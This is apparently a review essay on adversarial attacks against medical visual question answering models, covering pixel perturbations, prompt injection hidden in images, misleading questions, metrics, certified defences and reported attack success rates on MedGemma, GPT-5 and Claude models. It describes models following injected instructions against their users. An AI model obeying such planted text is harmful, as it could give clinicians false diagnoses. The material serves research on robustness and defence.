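# Adversarial Vulnerability of Medical Visual Question Answering Systems and the Risks for Clinical Decisions

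## What medical visual question answering is and what counts as an attack

In medical visual question answering (medical VQA), software answers questions asked in ordinary language about a medical image, such as an X-ray, a scan, a photograph of a rash or a slide of tissue. Most current systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *SLAKE*, hoped that such systems would give doctors a second opinion, help train students and let patients learn more about their own health.

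Tampering with the input can make these systems answer wrongly. Researchers have known since the early 2010s that changes too slight for a person to see can cause errors in image recognition software. Medical VQA systems also take a text question, so an attacker can alter the question as well as the image. This endangers patients only if someone can alter the input and whoever reads the wrong answer fails to catch it.

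### One X-ray, from pixels to answer

Suppose a junior doctor uploads a chest X-ray and asks, "Is there a pneumothorax?" A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) use the same finding as an example in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*. They add that a senior colleague might then ask how large it is, because its size affects whether to treat it invasively.

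According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), MedGemma, an open medical model that Google released in 2025, first resizes each image to 896 by 896 pixels and rescales the pixel values to run from −1 to 1. A vision encoder then turns the image into numbers that the language part of the model can use. It divides the image into small patches and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each. The encoder has about 400 million parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and Google tuned it on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and text.

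A language model cannot use those vectors directly. *LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a medical model from Microsoft, converts them with a single linear projection. A learned matrix W turns the encoder's vectors v₁, …, vₙ into Wv₁, …, Wvₙ, which have the same format as the vectors that represent words. The language model receives these together with the question and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete, for example "No, there is no pneumothorax."

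No step in this chain checks that sentence against the X-ray. The image influences the probabilities, but so do the wording of the question and the patterns the language model learned in training. Visual grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on what the image shows, and it can be weak even when the encoder works well. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) compares MedGemma with its encoder, which Google also released separately, on four sets of skin images. Given the same list of candidate diagnoses, the encoder alone was right more often on all four sets, by 10.26 percentage points on average. Matching an image to a name is easier than writing an answer, so lost visual information may not explain the whole gap, but some of what the encoder detects seems not to reach the answer.

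Older systems select an answer instead of writing one. The system that Liu and colleagues tested in 2021 combined the outputs of an image network and a text network, then picked from a fixed list of answers found in its training data. Such a system can only err by picking the wrong answer. A model that writes freely can also describe a nonexistent lesion in fluent clinical prose, and it can follow instructions, including some that its user never gave.

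### Questions, test sets and scores

Closed questions offer a fixed choice, usually yes or no. Multiple-choice questions list several options, one of which is correct. Open questions, such as "What is abnormal about the lung?", let the model answer in its own words.

Four test sets recur in this field. VQA-RAD, by Lau and colleagues, has 315 radiology images and 3,515 questions from 15 clinical trainees. Its official split lets the same images appear in both the training and test portions, so the *MedGemma Technical Report* and *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) split the data differently to avoid this leak. SLAKE has 642 radiology images and 14,028 questions in English and Chinese, which doctors chose from templates, edited or wrote themselves. *PathVQA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used software to turn the captions of 4,998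 pathology images into 32,799 questions, about half of them yes/no. Google later left this set out of MedGemma's training because of possible quality problems. *OmniMedVQA* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024), by far the largest, converted 73 existing medical datasets into 127,995 multiple-choice questions on 118,010 images of 12 kinds, with ChatGPT-3.5 generating the wrong options.

These datasets mostly pair one two-dimensional image with one short question. A radiologist usually has a stack of images and the patient's history, so a score on any of the four is a limited guide to clinical performance.

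Closed questions are scored by accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Random guessing would score about 50% on a balanced yes/no set. On the closed questions in VQA-RAD's test portion, answering "yes" every time scores 42.8% and answering "no" every time scores 48.9%. These figures do not add up to 100% because a few questions offer other choices, such as left or right. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a newer set of CT and MRI questions, scores questions whose correct answer is "yes" separately from those whose correct answer is "no". A model that always answers "yes" then scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, a bias that a single average would hide.

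Hu and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions either by matching the model's reply to the most similar option or by taking the option the model rated most probable. The two methods can give very different accuracies. BLIP-2, a general model and the best of the twelve they tested, scored 50.69% by the first and 33.43% by the second, against 28.28% for random guessing.

Random guessing is a low baseline, because a model can learn which answers tend to go with which questions. *SURE-VQA* (Kahl, Erkan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the closed questions of OVQA, another medical dataset. Giving each question its most frequent answer from the training data scored 73.6%, and models trained without images averaged 72%. A system could therefore score 75% on those questions while making almost no use of the images.

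Open questions are the hardest to mark because a right answer can be phrased in many ways and there are many near misses, although random guessing scores almost nothing. *AMANDA* (2025) scores by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. The MedGemma team used a related measure, token F1, which also penalises surplus words. Both measures handle negation poorly. If the reference answer is "there is a pneumothorax" and the model replies "there is no pneumothorax", three of the four reference words match and recall is 75%. BLEU, a word-matching measure from machine translation, performed even worse in tests by Lau and colleagues. Answering "no" to every closed question scored 0.832 on BLEU, while the most accurate trained model scored 0.168, although manual marking found it right 60.6% of the time.

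Many researchers therefore use a second language model to grade answers. In *RadImageNet-VQA*, the automatic judge agreed with people on 90.6% of a sample of 380 answers. That is usable, but with disagreement on about one answer in ten, an effect of two or three points on open questions is hard to trust. *MORQA* (2025) finds that results on open medical questions depend heavily on the choice of metric.

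### Medical models and general chatbots

A medical model usually starts as a general one and gets further training on medical images and text. LLaVA-Med was built from LLaVA, and MedGemma was built from Gemma 3. A general chatbot that accepts images will also answer the pneumothorax question, whether or not its maker intended that use.

Specialising models for medicine has not reliably made them more accurate. The best medical model that Hu and colleagues tested, MedVInT, scored 41.50%, nine points below the general model BLIP-2, and LLaVA-Med scored 28.78%, level with guessing. Those models are now old. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) finds several open models ahead of OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 on SLAKE and five other sets, and credits the training on medical data. Kahl and colleagues tuned LLaVA-Med 1.5 and the non-medical LLaVA 1.6 on the same tasks and found that the two tied on 64% to 90%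 of answers.

The more useful difference for an attacker is whether a model's parameters are public. Developers of open medical models such as MedGemma publish them, so anyone can download and study them, whereas the makers of most commercial chatbots keep theirs private. Models also share components, so a weakness in a common part may well recur across products that look unrelated. Six of the twelve models that Hu and colleagues compared used the same type of vision encoder.

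### Four facts about an attacker

An attack needs someone who wants the system to fail. The type of attack depends on what the attacker wants, what they can change, what they know about the model and what they must keep hidden.

Some attackers would accept any wrong answer. Others need a particular one, such as "no" when asked about a pneumothorax that the X-ray shows, or a disease the patient doesn't have, to support an insurance claim. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have them and can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs. A transfer attack is a black-box attack prepared on one model, typically an open one, and then used on another.

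The most technically demanding attack is the adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input, computed to make a model answer wrongly. In the X-ray case, the attacker alters pixels and has to keep the change from being seen. Researchers usually enforce this with a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), the largest change allowed to any pixel value. This means |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, where xᵢ is the original value and x′ᵢ the altered one. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 lets each pixel become one step lighter or darker. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) presents a transfer attack of this family that aims at wrong diagnoses which still sound clinically plausible. It assesses concealment by image fidelity, a property of the pixels that doesn't establish whether a radiologist would notice the change.

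In prompt injection, the attacker places an instruction in the text or image that a model reads, and the model follows it against its user's intention. The attacker doesn't need the arithmetic described above and can leave the lungs in an X-ray unchanged. The added writing has to go unnoticed, which may be easy if nobody looks at the file after it leaves the archive and before it reaches the model.

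A misleading question adds misleading information to the text and leaves the image unchanged, for instance by mentioning that a senior colleague has already ruled out a pneumothorax. This requires no knowledge of the model and often no concealment. A doctor might type the same remark in good faith and be wrong, so it counts as an attack only if somebody adds it to mislead the model. Most models tested in *Aloe-Vision* got substantially worse when misleading information came with the question, including some, such as Hulu-Med and Lingshu, that did well without it.

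In a fabricated-image attack, the attacker replaces the patient's image or edits it to add or remove a finding. The model may still describe the image correctly, for example by reporting a pneumothorax that is visible in an image of someone else's chest. The forgery has to convince people, and its success depends little on how the model works.

Tampering with reference material works only against systems that look up guidelines or earlier reports before answering. The attacker plants a false document among these documents but doesn't alter the X-ray or the question, so inspecting either one would not reveal the attack.

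Most wrong answers involve no attacker. A model that misses a faint pneumothorax on an untouched X-ray has made an ordinary error. If accuracy falls because a hospital installs a new scanner, or because the patients are younger than those in the training data, the cause is a distribution shift. Such shifts can greatly reduce accuracy. When Kahl and colleagues trained LLaVA-Med 1.5 on SLAKE's CT and MRI images, it lost a larger share of its accuracy on X-rays than on familiar kinds of image with medium-strength artificial blur, noise and brightness changes. Simply rewording a question can also cause errors. Lau and colleagues asked a 2018 model 151 questions in two phrasings each, and it behaved differently on 48 pairs (31.8%). For example, it answered yes to "Is the heart enlarged?" and no to "Is cardiomegaly present?", which mean the same thing.

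An attack and an accident can thus produce identical inputs, but an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail, while ordinary variation arises by chance. A model's average score across hospitals is therefore a poor guide to its worst case, and a hospital cannot use the success rate of a determined attack to estimate how often the model will be wrong in routine use.

### Measures that disagree

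Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on attacked inputs. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) reports a robust accuracy of 84.45% on OmniMedVQA for a model trained on attacked inputs so that it learns to answer them correctly, a method called adversarial training. The paper reports a gain of 59 percentage points, so robust accuracy without the defence was about 25%, roughly what guessing would score on that benchmark.

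They also guarantee, to a stated confidence, that an answer will not change if the input change is smaller than a certified radius. This radius is measured in the L₂ norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, so it is not directly comparable with a budget that limits each pixel separately.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their stated goal, which each study defines for itself. Flip rate is the share of cases in which a model changes its answer after an edit that should not matter, whether or not the first answer was right. The invented counts below are for two models that answer the same 100 yes/no questions before and after an attack. Here an attack succeeds if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the success rate excludes questions the model already had wrong.

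| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, right after | 50 | 55 |
| Right before, wrong after | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong before, right after | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong before, wrong after | 10 | 40 |
| **Clean accuracy** | 80% | 60% |
| **Robust accuracy** | 60% | 55% |
| **Attack success rate** | 30 of 80 = 37.5% | 5 of 60 = 8.3% |
| **Flip rate** | 40% | 5% |

Model A is more accurate than Model B, even under attack, but Model B looks far safer by attack success rate and flip rate. A low flip rate is not enough to make a model safe, because a model that answered "no" to everything would have a flip rate of zero and would miss every pneumothorax. The attack changed 40 of Model A's answers, but its accuracy fell by only 20 points because ten of the changes corrected a mistake. The attack success rate also depends on which questions are counted. A study that counted successes over all 100 questions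 would report 30% for Model A from the same answers, and a study only of attacks that hide a pneumothorax would count only the X-rays that show one.

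## Theory: why small image changes can alter an answer, and what can be guaranteed

A change as small as four brightness steps out of 255 could turn a "yes" into a "no". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using only multiplication and addition.

### How small changes add up

A very simple model could answer the pneumothorax question with a weighted sum. It multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, then adds the products and a constant b to get a score s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 1 means 73%.

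An attacker who wants a "no" lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. If the perturbation budget lets each value change by at most ε, the score can fall by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). This equals εmn, where m is the average absolute weight, so for a given m the maximum fall grows with the number of values n even if ε stays the same.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.001, and each value may move by up to 4/255. Changing one value shifts the score by at most about 0.000016. If every value moves by the full 4/255 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.36. A score of 1 then drops to −1.36, and the probability of "yes" falls from 73% to 20%.

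If the same changes have random signs, most of them cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values. Here the shift is √150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 0.006, so "yes" stays at 73%. The aligned changes produce a shift 388 times as large, although both versions alter every value by the same amount. High initial confidence gives some protection. If the model starts at 99%, the aligned attack leaves "yes" at 90%.

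Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attack, in both testing and training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits with random noise added, and these networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of digits altered by an attack. A network trained only on unaltered digits misclassified 89.4%. Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

### Finding the harmful direction

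A neural network has no single fixed weight for each pixel, so an attacker uses the gradient instead. The loss L(θ, x, y) is high when a model with parameters θ, given image x, assigns a low probability to the right answer y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the signs of the gradient:

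x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In FGSM, the attacker computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For a weighted-sum model, no other attack within the budget raises the loss more. On one such model, which classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was large, but the digits were still readable. For a deep network, FGSM gives only a rough estimate of the strongest attack, because it assumes that the gradient at the original image still holds at the edge of the budget.

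Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π caps each value's change from the original at ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that FGSM is the one-step case. They ran PGD on small image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The experiments support this conjecture but do not prove it, so a model that withstands PGD, a strong attack, may still fail against a stronger one.

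Both methods are white-box attacks because they need the model's gradient and hence its parameters, but an attacker can also use the resulting images in a transfer attack.

### Real models are not linear

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear argument on networks that are exactly linear within small regions of the input space but change slope from one region to the next. They counted the regions crossed by the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many regions, usually more than a line of equal length in a random direction. If the linear argument held strictly, both images would lie in the same region.

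They then tried a weaker form of the argument, which assumes only that the slope stays roughly the same along the way. But the gradient at the original image was off by more than 250% on average.

The shift of 2.36 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for MedGemma or any other real system. It is still true that an image has a great many values and that an attacker can choose a direction for each. Goodfellow and colleagues' stronger claim, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, is harder to support. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions, so they were more linear than ordinary ones. They leave open whether greater linearity causes the resistance or results from it. Their networks were also small classifiers, and it is unclear how much of this applies to a vision-language model with billions of parameters.

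### When the output is a sentence

For a system that picks from a fixed list, the loss depends on a single probability, that of the right answer. A vision-language model writes its answer token by token, so the loss of a whole answer y₁, y₂, … is a sum with one term per token:

L = −log P(y₁ | image, question) − log P(y₂ | image, question, y₁) − …

The formulas for FGSM and PGD stay the same, with this sum as the loss. The gradient runs back through the language model and the vision encoder to the pixels.

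When a model answers in free text, it is harder to tell whether an attack has worked, because a high loss does not always mean a wrong answer. If the right answer is "There is a pneumothorax", an attack can raise the loss a great deal by making the model write "Air is visible between the lung and the chest wall", which is just as correct. An attack can also reverse the diagnosis by raising the loss on a single token, changing "a" to "no". Pramana and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing only the final answers before and after the attack, but their method also counts an attack as successful when it corrects a mistake.

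### A guarantee made from noise

A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks have broken many defences that at first seemed to work. They analyse randomized smoothing, a method that offers a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

The system makes many copies of the image and adds fresh random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, separately for every value. The model answers the same question about each copy, and the system returns the most frequent answer. From the counts it computes p, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that a noisy copy yields that answer. If p is above one half, the majority answer cannot change for any alteration of the image shorter than the certified radius

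R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. For p = 0.90 it is 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

When an attacker shifts the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and the proof relies on the large overlap between the old and new clouds when the shift is short. Cohen and colleagues considered every model that gives the majority answer with probability p on the original cloud, and showed that a shift of length d lowers this probability most for a linear model. The linear model's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. No other model's probability can fall further, so the guarantee holds for any network.

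With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, R is about 0.32. At half that distance, the majority answer would still win at least 74% of the votes. The radius is an L₂ length, so tiny changes to every value add up to a long one:

| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | L₂ length | Within R = 0.32? |
|---|---|---|
| One value by 80 steps of 255 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 100 values by 8 steps | 0.31 | Yes |
| 1,000 values by 4 steps | 0.50 | No |
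| Every value by 1 step | 1.5 | No |
| Every value by 4 steps | 6.1 | No |

The attack in the earlier example, which changes every value by 4/255, is about 19 times as long as the guaranteed radius. Brightening the whole picture by 4/255 is a change of the same length. Outside the radius, the answer may stay the same, but this is not guaranteed.

Adding more noisy copies increases the certified radius only slowly. Cohen and colleagues calculated that if about 100,000 copies all yield the same answer, the certified radius is roughly 4σ, with 99.9% confidence. At σ = 0.25, that is 1.0. Even in this best case, a radius of 6.1 would require a σ of about 1.5, more than the whole range from black to white.

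Stronger noise also destroys detail. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers were 67% accurate with σ at 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. The share of images both classified correctly and certified was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Larger images tolerate more noise, but a faint line at the edge of a lung may disappear well before a dog becomes unrecognisable. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images to help them cope, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, describes PromptSmooth, which takes less computation and helps medical models cope with noise by adapting the text prompt.

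Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds with a 2019 image network. A vision-language model that needed one second per answer would take 28 hours to produce 100,000 answers. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that 1,000 or even 100 answers are enough, with little loss. But even if all 1,000 answers are identical, they certify a radius of at most about 2.5σ at the same confidence.

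Free-text answers can also split the vote, because two noisy copies of an image may yield the same diagnosis in different words. Seferis and colleagues use a second language model to group answers by meaning before counting them. If this model errs at rate e, and a share q of answers appears to agree, the true share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). They show that q does not overstate the true share when q is above one half and e is below one half.

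That result assumes only two kinds of answer and a grader that confuses them equally often in both directions. It may fail if the grader overlooks negation. Suppose 40% of the answers report a pneumothorax and 60% deny one, and the grader misreads a fifth of the denials as reports but never misreads a report as a denial. The grader then counts 52% of the answers as reports, and the system certifies the minority answer.

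### Outside the certificate

A certificate for medical VQA covers one image with one question. Each new prompt in effect creates a new classifier that needs its own certificate, according to *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023). A guarantee for "Is there a pneumothorax?" therefore doesn't cover "Has the lung collapsed?", or the same question with a misleading remark added. Pramana and colleagues state a certificate of this kind but report no certified radii.

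Certifying the image and the question separately does not guarantee the answer when both change. Suppose 90% of noisy copies yield "yes". Rewording the question or changing pixels might each cut that to 60% without altering the majority, but both together could bring it below half. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that separate certificates do not combine in general, and they derive a joint one that allows a set number of changed tokens along with an L₂ change to the image. They tested it on deciding whether a picture and its caption are unsafe together, a yes/no task far simpler than writing a radiology answer.

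Hidden writing falls outside the radius too. The table shows that even very faint lettering that changes 1,000 values by four steps exceeds it, and larger or darker lettering exceeds it by more. Smoothing also starts from the image it receives, so if an instruction is already on the X-ray and the model follows it on most of the noisy copies, the system will certify the answer the attacker wanted.

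A certified answer can still be wrong. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) distinguishes a robust model, whose answer stays the same throughout a region, from a robustly correct one, whose answer is also right throughout. A model that always answers "no" would have a flip rate of zero and the largest certified radius the sample size permits. A model with weak visual grounding can also score well, because image noise has little effect on answers that barely depend on the image. Certified radii are therefore informative only alongside the share of certified answers that are correct.

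### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Cohen and colleagues' falling scores fit a wider pattern described by Tsipras and colleagues (2019), whom they cite, in which networks with higher robust accuracy tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Pramana and colleagues saw a small drop of this kind in a 2025 medical model, whose accuracy fell from 95.43% to 92.77%.

There is a theoretical reason to expect it. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low under the worst permitted change δ:

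minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y)

A faint cue, such as a slight difference in texture, might average two brightness steps above neutral in X-rays with a pneumothorax and two below in X-rays without one. A model that combines thousands of such cues could be very accurate. But an attacker who can change brightness by up to four steps can turn every +2 into a −2, so that the cues point to the wrong answer. To withstand this attack, a model has to ignore these cues, so it also loses the information they carry in unaltered X-rays.

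The argument depends on how much of the useful information is that faint. A model can be both accurate and robust when strong cues are enough to determine the answer. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training on handwritten digits reduced the error on unaltered images from 0.94% to 0.84%. But digits are an easy case because they are bold strokes on a plain background, while a small pneumothorax is much closer to the faint cue in the example.

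Another objection is that the loss of accuracy reflects the limits of particular models and training methods. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, so a small model may lose accuracy that a larger one would keep. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that better training methods would ease the conflict between accuracy and resistance to attack. They noted that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists attack, but training won't necessarily find it. The theory shows how a trade-off can arise, but not that medical VQA must have one or how large it would be.

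Even a small loss of accuracy on unaltered images matters, because it affects patients whether or not anyone attacks the system, and the defence helps only when someone does. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points on unaltered images and raises it by 57 points on attacked ones. It improves average accuracy only if attackers alter more than one image in 20. A hospital that expects far fewer attacks could still want the defence if it fears that an attacker would choose the cases where a wrong answer does the most harm.

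## Experiments in which the attacker has the whole model

Because MedGemma's parameters are public, an attacker can run a white-box attack on it without breaking into any system. In December 2025, Pramana and colleagues published tests of attacks on MedGemma and several Qwen models, Alibaba's general vision-language models. They also built a defended model, SafeMed-R1, which lost almost 3 points of accuracy on unaltered images and gained 56 to 59 points on attacked ones.

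### SafeMed-R1

Pramana and colleagues took 88,995 image-question pairs from OmniMedVQA, covering eight image types from CT to microscopy, and held back 17,662 for testing. They used the rest to fine-tune two versions of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. One version answers at once, and the other writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning version also went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote several responses to each question, a separate language model scored the reasoning, and training made the high-scoring responses more likely.

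SafeMed-R1 uses the same training method but adds adversarial training to both stages. In the second stage, PGD searches for changes that lower the reasoning score instead of raising the loss. Adversarial training took 192 hours per image type, a third longer than the 144 hours for ordinary training.

The table gives accuracy on the test questions, with all eight image types weighted equally.

| Model | Unaltered images | Under PGD attack |
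|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 61.50% | 52.63% |
| MedGemma-4B, untuned | 68.75% | 54.38% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 75.00% | 57.75% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untuned | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned, answers at once | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned, reasons first | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| SafeMed-R1, answers at once | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| SafeMed-R1, reasons first | 91.47% | 84.45% |

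Ordinary fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 17 points and lowered robust accuracy by 33. Someone who chose a model by its clean accuracy would therefore pick one of the two weakest under attack.

Pramana and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning makes a model more robust, because the SafeMed-R1 version that reasons first did 2.2 points better under attack. But that version also had an extra stage of adversarial training, which could account for the gap. Without adversarial training, the version that reasons first did slightly worse under attack. They also claim that their method preserves the quality of clinical reasoning, but they report only the accuracy of final answers.

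### How strong was the attack?

A perfect attack would leave an undefended model with no right answers, because an attacker who knows the right option can push the model towards any of the others. Under attack, the fine-tuned models still got about a quarter of the questions right. This is close to the score expected from random guessing on OmniMedVQA as a whole, though Pramana and colleagues give no guessing score for their own selection of questions. The attack was more effective on MRI questions, where the version that reasons before answering scored 17%.

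Attacks have done more damage to other models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports attacks that brought the performance of undefended models built on the general LLaVA design close to zero on everyday photographs. One possible reason for the difference is that an attack on a model that reasons before answering can raise the loss by garbling the reasoning while leaving the final answer correct.

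The untuned models lost only 9 to 19 points, which may be because the attack images were not computed for them. In the formulas, the attack uses the gradient of the model under test, but Pramana and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the altered images for each model. If they prepared the images once, on the fine-tuned model, the untuned models faced transfer attacks, which usually do less damage. Likewise, if the defended model's test images came from another model, its 84.45% is weak evidence of how SafeMed-R1 would perform against an attacker who has the model itself.

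Another possible explanation is that the text protects the untuned models, since a pixel attack leaves the question and answer options intact. *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* (Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues, 2025) found that models combining images with text resisted attacks better than models with a single type of input. But the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B answered the same kind of question and still collapsed, so the text alone can't explain the pattern.

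### Eighteen confirmed cancers

In a small study from the Kyushu Institute of Technology, *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) attacked MedGemma using 18 cases of cancer confirmed by tissue examination. Three cases each came from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and dermatology. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time with access to MedGemma's parameters, compared with 37% when the images were prepared on other models and transferred.

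In the SafeMed-R1 tests, MedGemma had a net loss of about a fifth of its correct answers, which is closer to the Kyushu transfer rate than to the white-box rate. The comparison is loose because the questions differed and the Kyushu study is a conference abstract that doesn't state a budget or define success. Still, it adds to the suspicion that SafeMed-R1 didn't test MedGemma against the strongest available attack.

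Shiroshima and Takemoto also tried transfer attacks and prompt injection on three commercial models. All four models date from 2025.

| Model | White-box success | Transfer success | Prompt injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | over 80% | 37% | 38% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | not possible | 6% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | not possible | 44% | 57% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | not possible | 17% | 69% |

Claude 4 Sonnet resisted nearly all the transferred images, but injected instructions worked on it about half the time, so resistance to one kind of attack is poor evidence of resistance to the other. Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training protects against prompt injection, since injections succeeded least often against MedGemma. But MedGemma was the only medical model in the comparison, and other explanations are just as good. For example, it may be worse at following instructions of any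 kind.

The sample is too small to rank the models with confidence. If GPT-5's 44% is 8 of 18 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 66%. For Claude 4.1 Opus, 3 of 18 would give about 6% to 39%, so the intervals overlap. The abstract also doesn't report accuracy on the unaltered images, so the models might have missed some of these cancers anyway. Every case was a cancer, so the study can't show whether an attack could make a model report cancer in a healthy patient.

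### Attacking only the vision encoder

An attacker may need only part of the model. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) used only the vision encoder's parameters, without access to the question, the answer or the language model. They tested the attack on a version of LLaVA-Med whose encoder, MedITok, is a discrete tokenizer, which replaces each vector it computes from the image with the nearest entry, or code, in a fixed codebook.

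One experiment compared two attacks that push vectors across the boundary where the nearest code changes. One attack stops pushing a vector once its code has changed, while the other continues. The questions were easy and concerned the type of image and the part of the body. The comparison covers only the 99 image-question pairs that the model answered correctly before the attack.

| Budget | Attack | Codes changed | Distance moved | Answers still right |
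|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Stops at the boundary | 99.5% | 24.9 | 96% |
| 2/255 | Keeps going | 98.7% | 50.6 | 59% |
| 4/255 | Stops at the boundary | 99.9% | 32.2 | 97% |
| 4/255 | Keeps going | 99.8% | 65.1 | 13% |
| 8/255 | Stops at the boundary | 100% | 38.6 | 98% |
| 8/255 | Keeps going | 100% | 71.3 | 1% |

The distance that the vectors move fits these results much better than the number of changed codes, which can't explain them because it is almost the same in every row. A plausible reason is that neighbouring codes represent similar visual content. Replacing a code with its neighbour would then change the content only slightly, while replacing it with a distant code would change it completely. After the attack that keeps going, the model described a chest X-ray as an image of the abdomen showing the liver.

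This supports the view that pixel changes do harm by moving the encoder's output a long way, even when the attacker ignores the language model. It does not quite prove it, because the two attacks may also push vectors in different directions. Counting changed codes would be a useless way to measure danger when testing such an encoder, because the two attacks would appear equally bad.

The experiment used only 60 images: 20 chest X-rays, 20 photographs of the retina and 20 of skin lesions. The results were less clear for questions about disease than for the easy ones. The model answered "no" to the pneumonia question for all 20 chest X-rays, ten of which showed pneumonia, so its 50% accuracy reflected no diagnostic skill that an attack could impair.

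Before the attack, the model diagnosed 17 retina images and 16 skin images correctly. Among these, at the largest perturbation budget, the attack that keeps going made the model report diabetic eye disease in all seven healthy retinas and miss it in three of the ten affected ones. The model also called all six malignant lesions benign and two of the ten benign lesions malignant. The errors on each question were mostly in one direction, so the attack may work by destroying useful visual information, leaving the model to give a habitual answer.

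The milder attack, which stops at the boundary, also reduced correct diagnoses, from 17 to 14 out of 20 on the retina images and from 16 to 12 on the skin images. The 98% figure therefore applies to recognising that an image shows an eye, not to diagnosis.

Loughzali and colleagues also measured how well simple classifiers could detect disease from the codes. They used AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. At a budget of 2/255, the attack that keeps going cut MedITok's AUC from 0.919 to 0.239. The AUC of UniTok, an encoder with the same design but trained on general images, fell only from 0.907 to 0.721. Medical training gave no protection in this pair, though the encoders' training may differ in other ways.

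### Does adversarial training hold up?

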